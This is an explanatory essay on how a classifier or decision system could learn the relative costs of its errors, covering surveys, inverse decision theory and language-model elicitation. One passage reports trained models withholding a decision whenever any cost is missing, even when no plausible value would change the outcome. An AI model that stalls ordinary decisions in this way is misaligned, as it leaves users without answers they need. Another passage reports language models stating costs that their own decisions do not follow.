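The system can test the first explanation by offering more extreme numbers, but the numbers in this study were already extreme. Using a scan that flags an extra 85% of healthy people, the typical limit for patients, is hardly different from sending everyone for further tests. Many patients who accepted a trade may have been close to refusing one.

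A refusal can also mean that the question is too general. Garrett and Mitchell quote other researchers who suggest that people answer "can't choose" in surveys about trials because their choice depends on the seriousness of the crime or the defendant's record. Such a person may well have a different cost ratio for each kind of case, so the system should ask about particular cases.

Leaving out everyone who refuses to answer would be a mistake. If most of them care far more about missed cancers than other people do, the remaining answers will overstate how important false alarms are to the whole group.

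### Whose costs the system should learn

Russell's algorithm asks its designer which errors are worse. For a designer at Google, an insult is bad partly because it embarrasses the company, but only if somebody makes it public. Suppose a public scandal is as bad for the company as 10,000 harmless mistakes, and one insult in 1,000 causes a scandal. On average, each insult is then as bad for the company as 10 harmless mistakes. The person in the photo is insulted every time and might consider it 500 times as bad as a harmless mistake. If the system gives "gorilla" a probability of 0.95, it prints "gorilla" with the company's ratio of 10 and "person" with the insulted person's ratio of 500.

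The company's ratio can also be too high for its users, such as those who wanted to find their own pictures of gorillas after Google blocked the label.

Domain experts usually know more about an error's consequences. The health professionals in the bowel scan study presumably knew better than the patients what follow-up tests involve, which may be why they accepted fewer false alarms. But they weren't the ones whose cancer the scan might miss. Experts can also be wrong about what other people want. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* mentions physicians who often predicted that patients would prefer no screening when the patients wanted it.

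Legal scholars have made a similar mistake about the public. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, criticizes Blackstone's principle but still says it matches most people's deeply felt intuitions. Garrett and Mitchell's surveys suggest that it does not, and Uhl (2023), in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person go Free*, also concludes that the public hardly shares the lawyers' view.

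Asking the people affected is easiest when both errors harm the same person, as in cancer screening. In a photo application, an insulting label harms the person in the picture, while a missing label harms whoever is searching. Someone harmed by only one of these errors has little reason to give the other its full weight. The system would have to ask both groups, and their answers would probably conflict.

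The general public includes both groups, but not in equal numbers. In the Finnish survey, only 2.1% of respondents, about 33 people, said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination there. Wernick and colleagues note that this kind of screening may be biased against some groups, so the people it is most likely to flag wrongly may have had almost no influence on the result. A representative survey about the gorilla label would have the same problem, since most respondents would never be the target of that insult.

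One remedy is to ask people to imagine suffering the error themselves. The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) describes a study that asked over 500 US adults which trial error is worse as a matter of policy and which they would personally rather suffer the consequences of. A majority answered the policy question with wrongful conviction. The remedy works only if people can picture the harm. A white designer can imagine being called a gorilla, but the word doesn't carry the same history for them.

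### Why an average can misrepresent everyone

When people disagree, averaging their cost ratios seems like a fair compromise. Suppose that in Garrett and Mitchell's survey, the 25% who consider wrongful convictions worse put the ratio at 10, the 61% in the middle put it at 1, and the 14% who consider wrongful acquittals worse put it at 0.1. The average is 3.1, which makes a wrongful conviction seem about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

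The same opinions can be expressed the other way round, as how many times worse a wrongful acquittal is than a wrongful conviction. The three groups' ratios then become 0.1, 1 and 10, and the average is 2.0, so the same people now seem to consider wrongful acquittals twice as bad. With the first average, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 76%, and with the second when it is above 33%, but none of the three groups would choose either threshold.

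The problem is that each calculation uses the same unit for everyone. The first treats a wrongful acquittal as equally bad for all the designers, and the second treats a wrongful conviction that way. Averaging is safer when the system is uncertain about one designer's ratio, because the system can fix the loss from a harmless mistake for that designer and use it throughout.

The median avoids the problem because it picks out the same person whichever way the ratio is written. Here the median is 1, the majority's answer. When the system chooses between two labels, the median ratio also selects the label that most people's ratios support. But if most users will never receive the insult, the median lets them outvote those who will.

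Reporting the groups separately at least keeps the disagreement visible. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked two samples of the UK public to weigh the benefits of screening against its harms in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*. They used a statistical method to look for groups of respondents with different preferences instead of assuming that everyone's were the same. Even the ten people in Ali and colleagues' cancer study differed widely.

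### Repeating, deliberating and reporting a range

Repeating questions helps with random mistakes, as long as people don't remember their earlier answers. Changing the order of the options, as Boerstler and colleagues did, makes them less likely to remember. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will be their usual one about 95% of the time. But some participants were close to 50% on the disputed pairs, and for them more repetition would only confirm that they have no settled answer.

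Repeated questions can also show whose answers are consistent. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked participants what a robot should do in 1,800 scenarios, repeated 20 of them, and gave more weight to the people whose answers changed less. This is reasonable if inconsistency comes from inattention. But in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who considered more features were less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent. Weighting by consistency could favor people who apply one simple rule over people who find the question difficult for good reasons.

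A statistical model of random error has a similar limitation, because it assumes the designer's view is fixed. It can correct for errors a designer makes when tired, but it will also treat a change of mind as noise, at least until many new answers have accumulated.

Giving people information before they answer may bring them closer to a considered view. Charvin, Launoy and Berchi (2020), in *The effect of information on prostate cancer screening decision process*, surveyed 1,024 men aged 50 to 75 and randomly assigned half of them to watch an informative video first. The video seemed to make men more inclined to turn down screening. Information can therefore change the answers, but whoever makes the video gains some influence over the resulting loss function. Taking longer to answer may not help much by itself. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, answers that took at least nine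 seconds were no more stable than the rest.

The system can also keep a range of ratios instead of a single one. For the designer whose answers imply a ratio between 5 and 20, the range matters only for photos with a probability of "gorilla" between 0.83 and 0.95, and the system can ask about those photos or leave them unlabeled. This works less well when the range comes from different people. If their ratios for trial errors run from 0.1 to 10, they disagree about every defendant whose probability of guilt is between 9% and 91%. Asking more questions would measure this disagreement more precisely but wouldn't reduce it, so someone still has to decide whose ratio the system should use.

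## Learning the costs without asking the designer

When people act without being sure of the facts, their decisions reveal how bad they consider each error. A doctor who treats a patient for a suspected heart attack when its probability is 10% must think that missing a heart attack is at least nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. A system could learn the costs from such decisions without asking the designer. It could also get them from a language model, which has been trained on much of what people have written about harm.

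### What a doctor's decisions reveal

Inverse decision theory infers a person's cost ratio from decisions they made under uncertainty. Earlier researchers had proposed it for doctors' treatment decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions it needs. Two years earlier, Russell had suggested asking the designer.

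Their running example is an emergency-room doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose the doctor's costs are:

| | No heart attack | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doesn't treat | 0 | 100 |
| Doctor treats | 5 | 5 |

Laidlaw and Russell reduce such a table to a single number, c, which carries the same information as the cost ratio. It is the extra cost of a false alarm divided by the extra costs of a false alarm and a miss together, each compared with the correct decision for the same patient:

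c = (5 − 0) / ((5 − 0) + (100 − 5)) = 0.05

A doctor who minimizes expected cost treats every patient whose posterior probability of a heart attack is at least some threshold c. In inverse decision theory, an observer finds c from the doctor's decisions and calculates (1 − c)/c, the ratio of the cost of missing a heart attack to the cost of treating a patient unnecessarily. If c is 5%, the ratio is 19. If the observer knows only that the doctor treats a patient at 6% and sends another home at 4%, c lies between those values and the ratio is between about 16 and 24.

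To find c within a tolerance of ε, the observer needs to see a decision on each side of it that is at most ε away. Let p be the density of cases near the threshold, which is the share of patients in a narrow band of probabilities divided by the width of the band. Each new patient has a chance of at least pε of falling in the band just above c, so the chance that none of m patients does is at most e^(−pεm). The same holds for the band just below. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, it is enough to observe

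m ≥ log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives:

| Share of patients in each band (4–5% and 5–6%) | Density p | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 74 |
| 1% | 1 | 369 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 3,689 |

No method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor in the worst case. An interviewer can reach the same tolerance with six consistent answers instead of 369 observed decisions by running a binary search, asking whether the doctor would treat a patient at 50%, then at 25%, and so on. An observer has to wait for suitable patients to arrive, but observation takes none of the doctor's time, and the hospital may already have records of the decisions.

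Very large ratios are as hard to estimate here as in metric elicitation. Estimating a ratio of 10,000 to within a factor of two requires a tolerance of 0.00005, and so nearly 74,000 decisions if p is 1.

### Why clear-cut cases reveal nothing

Nobody would quarantine a traveler who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly reliable test, so that decision doesn't reveal whether someone cares more about public health or freedom of movement. When every probability is 0 or 1, all values of c lead to the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any method of estimating c will then be off by almost 0.25 for some values of c at least half the time, however many decisions it uses. A decision about a traveler with symptoms and no test result is more informative, because people with different priorities may disagree about what to do.

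This is a serious problem for a photo application. Unlike the classifier, someone labeling Alciné's photos by hand would have had no trouble seeing two people, and would have chosen "person" whether they considered the insult ten times or ten thousand times as bad as the harmless mistake. Even millions of human training labels therefore contain almost no information about this ratio. To learn it, an observer would have to look at people who act on the classifier's probabilities, such as the staff who set its cut-offs. Google acted on them when it decided to block "gorilla", but a single decision applied to every photo gives at best a lower limit on the ratio.

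Laidlaw and Russell argue that their results extend to more than two options, because a choice among many can be split into choices between pairs, as long as a preference between two options doesn't depend on the others. But 1,000 labels make 499,500 pairs, and each pair needs its own uncertain cases. Some pairs will have almost none, since hardly anyone has ever had to decide whether a blurry photo showed a concentration camp or a jungle gym.

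### Doctors who overlook some of the evidence

A doctor in a busy emergency room may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose those two measurements put a patient's probability of a heart attack at 10%, while the full medical record puts it at 2%, and the doctor treats the patient. The decision shows only that the doctor considers a miss at least 9 times as bad as a false alarm, but an observer who uses the full record will conclude that the doctor considers it at least 49 times as bad.

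If the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses, they can calculate the probabilities from that evidence alone, and Laidlaw and Russell show that they then need no more decisions than the formula above requires. If the observer doesn't know, they have to infer both the evidence and the ratio from the decisions. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² at high precision, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it. It also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using, and the proof requires a further technical condition on those rules. When the doctor relies on only a few of the available measurements, the number of decisions needed rises only slowly with the total number of measurements.

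The method fails if we assume only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best ones, because several values of c would then fit even unlimited data. Treating the doctor's errors as random doesn't solve this, since a doctor who always ignores one test makes a systematic mistake.

The most demanding assumption is that both the doctor and the observer know the true probability for each patient. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this is rarely true and suggest estimating the probabilities from data. But a hospital's data may leave out something the doctor saw, such as how pale the patient looked. If the doctor treats pale patients for that reason, the observer will wrongly infer a low threshold. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimize expected loss, and leave other theories of human choice to later work. If a doctor treats patients partly to avoid lawsuits, those decisions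 reflect costs to the doctor as well as to the patient.

### Reasons to observe instead of asking

Laidlaw and Russell point out that asking requires access to the person, which is impossible in many settings, and that decisions are often easier to obtain than experts' answers. They also doubt that people can accurately judge the abstract comparisons used in methods such as metric elicitation. They cite the description-experience gap, the difference between how people judge outcomes they read about and outcomes they experience. They suggest that observing real decisions could therefore be more accurate, but they don't test both methods on the same people.

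Decisions also reflect people's prejudices, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that systems that learn from those decisions could reproduce racism and sexism. Their method can help detect such prejudice if the observer estimates c separately for each group. Suppose a doctor treats insured patients when the probability of a heart attack is at least 5%, but uninsured patients only when it is at least 10%. The doctor is acting as if a missed heart attack were 19 times as bad as a false alarm for insured patients, but only 9 times as bad for uninsured ones. Asking the doctor directly probably wouldn't reveal this, because few doctors would admit to it and some may not know they do it. But a system that copied the doctor's costs would also copy the difference between the groups.

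### Asking a language model how bad an error is

A language model could answer a question about each of the 999,000 possible errors without taking any of the designer's time. *Game of Thought* (2026) already gets costs this way, using ChatGPT 5.2's scores from 1 to 10 for the severity of diseases and car faults as weights. A scale from 1 to 10 can't represent a ratio above 10, so it wouldn't work for the gorilla error.

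Comparisons seem to suit language models better than scores or full rankings. *Street-Level AI* (2025) ranks households in need by combining a model's pairwise answers, because asking for the whole ranking at once gives unreliable results. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) mentions a test in which ChatGPT-3.5's difficulty judgments had a correlation of 0.40 when it compared pairs, against 0.18 for absolute judgments. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the model must answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers can record how often it picks each option when its answers vary.

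Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the photo application in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* They had 25 university students rate image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one error about a person's gender, age, clothing color or type of clothing. Four language models rated the same descriptions. When the models and the students had the same material, their scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.78.

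The students considered gender errors the worst, followed by color errors. They rated descriptions with the wrong color 16 points lower than those with the wrong age, but three of the four models rated the two about equally. The fourth, Doubao, broadly reproduced the students' order but treated many of the differences as negligible. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The ratings measured the quality of a description, which isn't the same as the harm an error does.

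Models also tend to agree with people on easy moral comparisons. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models the same choices between kidney patients that people had faced in earlier studies. The models mostly agreed with the majority in favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They often disagreed when the patients differed in how many family members depended on them, or when several features conflicted. About 17% of the people's answers were minority answers, compared with 0.2–6% of the models'. Training the models on a small set of human decisions improved the match but didn't fully reproduce people's uncertainty. A designer who relied on a model without this training would get very consistent answers and might never learn that people disagree.

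Models also seem to have trouble combining good and bad acts as people do. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 people compared pairs of individuals by their past actions. In some pairs, one person had done something very good and something mildly bad, while the other had done two mildly good things. On these pairs, people's agreement with the average preference of ten models wasn't reliably different from chance. Agreement can also depend on the country. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations with national surveys that range from strongly positive to negative.

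### Stated costs and actual decisions

A language model that makes the final decision may not act on the costs it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the logic of inverse decision theory to models making medical diagnoses in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked each model for the probability of a disease and, separately, for a decision, which could be to defer. They then calculated the costs that best explained the decisions. These inferred costs matched 61–82% of each model's decisions, while the costs the models stated when asked in general terms matched only 24–58%. The models often said a missed disease was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The study doesn't show whether the stated or the inferred costs are closer to what doctors or patients want.

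Leaving costs unstated can greatly affect a model's decisions. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended emergency care for only 48% of true emergencies in a set of written cases. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, but couldn't test the service itself. The model's probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Default cost ratios varied widely across 18 versions and settings of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, so a hospital that doesn't state its priorities accepts whatever ratio its model uses. The researchers recommend that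 a system ask for the priorities or apply a clearly stated default that favors safety.

Stating the costs to a language model doesn't always work, however. Liu, Ding and Barrett (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested four models with three phrasings each. The decisions shifted the right way when either cost increased, and also ended up in the right order, in only 2 of the 12 combinations. So it seems safer to use a language model only to suggest costs, and to let an ordinary program calculate the expected costs and choose the label.

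### Models that ask for a missing cost

A language model can also write questions for people. *LILO* (2025) prompts a model for questions that would help predict which of two outcomes a decision maker prefers. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a way to choose questions about someone's taste in films. This method led to better recommendations than simply prompting a model to ask, but another model simulated the 200 users in that test, so the result provides little evidence about real people's answers.

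A model has to detect that a cost is missing before it can ask for it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained six small models to do this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026). In one case, a college must decide whether to offer a student academic support. Needless support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support when the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. In another version, the researchers replaced the cost of needless support with the irrelevant fact that the support takes about 45 minutes. The model should then report a probability, identify the missing cost and make no decision.

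The researchers removed the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both from half of the cases. Before training, when asked for a direct answer, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11–43% of cases. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%. After training, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the other five models reached at least 93%.

The trained models were not as good at using the costs they did have, making the wrong choice for their own stated probability in 12–27% of the complete cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore had one model check for missing costs and pass complete cases to another model, trained only to make decisions. This gave the best results for five of the six models, with 88–99% of cases correct overall. The researchers measured whether decisions fit the models' own probabilities, not whether those probabilities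 were accurate.

This training addresses only part of Russell's proposal. The models learn to name a missing cost but not to obtain it, which the researchers leave to future work. The models also learn to withhold a decision whenever a cost is missing, even if no plausible value would change the decision. If a student is 99.9% likely to drop out, the college should offer support unless needless support is more than 999 times as bad as a missed dropout, so asking about the cost would waste time. In a table with 999,000 unknown costs, knowing that some are missing doesn't help much in choosing which to ask about.

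### How reward models differ

Reward models also learn from comparisons. They predict which outputs people prefer, and developers use their scores to train language models. Hired raters usually see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* explains that the Bradley–Terry model can turn such choices into scores even if raters haven't compared every pair, because it estimates all the scores together.

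But when raters compare outputs for one request at a time, their choices may reveal little about how bad different types of error are, for the same reason that answers to Bhatia and colleagues' single-input questions do. A person labeled "gorilla" and a gorilla labeled "person" would both lose almost every comparison with the correct label, so we can't tell from the choices that one mistake is a hundred times as bad as the other.

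### If the designer only checks the costs

A language model could propose all 999,000 costs and leave the designer to correct them. At five seconds each, checking them all would take about eight months of full-time work. Checking the 1,000 errors that the model rates worst would take 83 minutes and should catch harmless errors that it rates too high.

Terrible errors that the model rates as harmless won't be on that list. Suppose 100 of them are scattered among the other 998,000. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the designer would have to check about 30,000, which is a week's work, and would still miss most of the terrible errors. Comparing several models' answers could help, but the models may make the same mistakes, as three of the four did about clothing color.

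The designer may also not notice that a ratio is far too low. In Ali and colleagues' study, people knew which error was worse but weren't confident about how much worse. If the model proposes 50 for the gorilla error, a designer might accept it, and might have accepted 5,000 just as readily. Showing the designer how the ratio affects the system's output would help. For example, with a ratio of 50, the system still prints "gorilla" on a photo that has a 1% chance of showing a person. The designer can reject that result without knowing the right ratio, though this means judging a trade-off again.

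Checking a language model's proposed costs can save the designer most of the work, but only if the model is already good at finding the worst errors. The model may be more useful for suggesting questions than for setting costs. In the jungle gym case, the classifier had no reason to query the designer. A language model asked which places would be most offensive to label as playground equipment might well have listed concentration camps, and the designer could have confirmed the harm in seconds. This would work best for harms that people have often written about. The model would miss a word that became an insult after its training, both when proposing costs and when suggesting questions.
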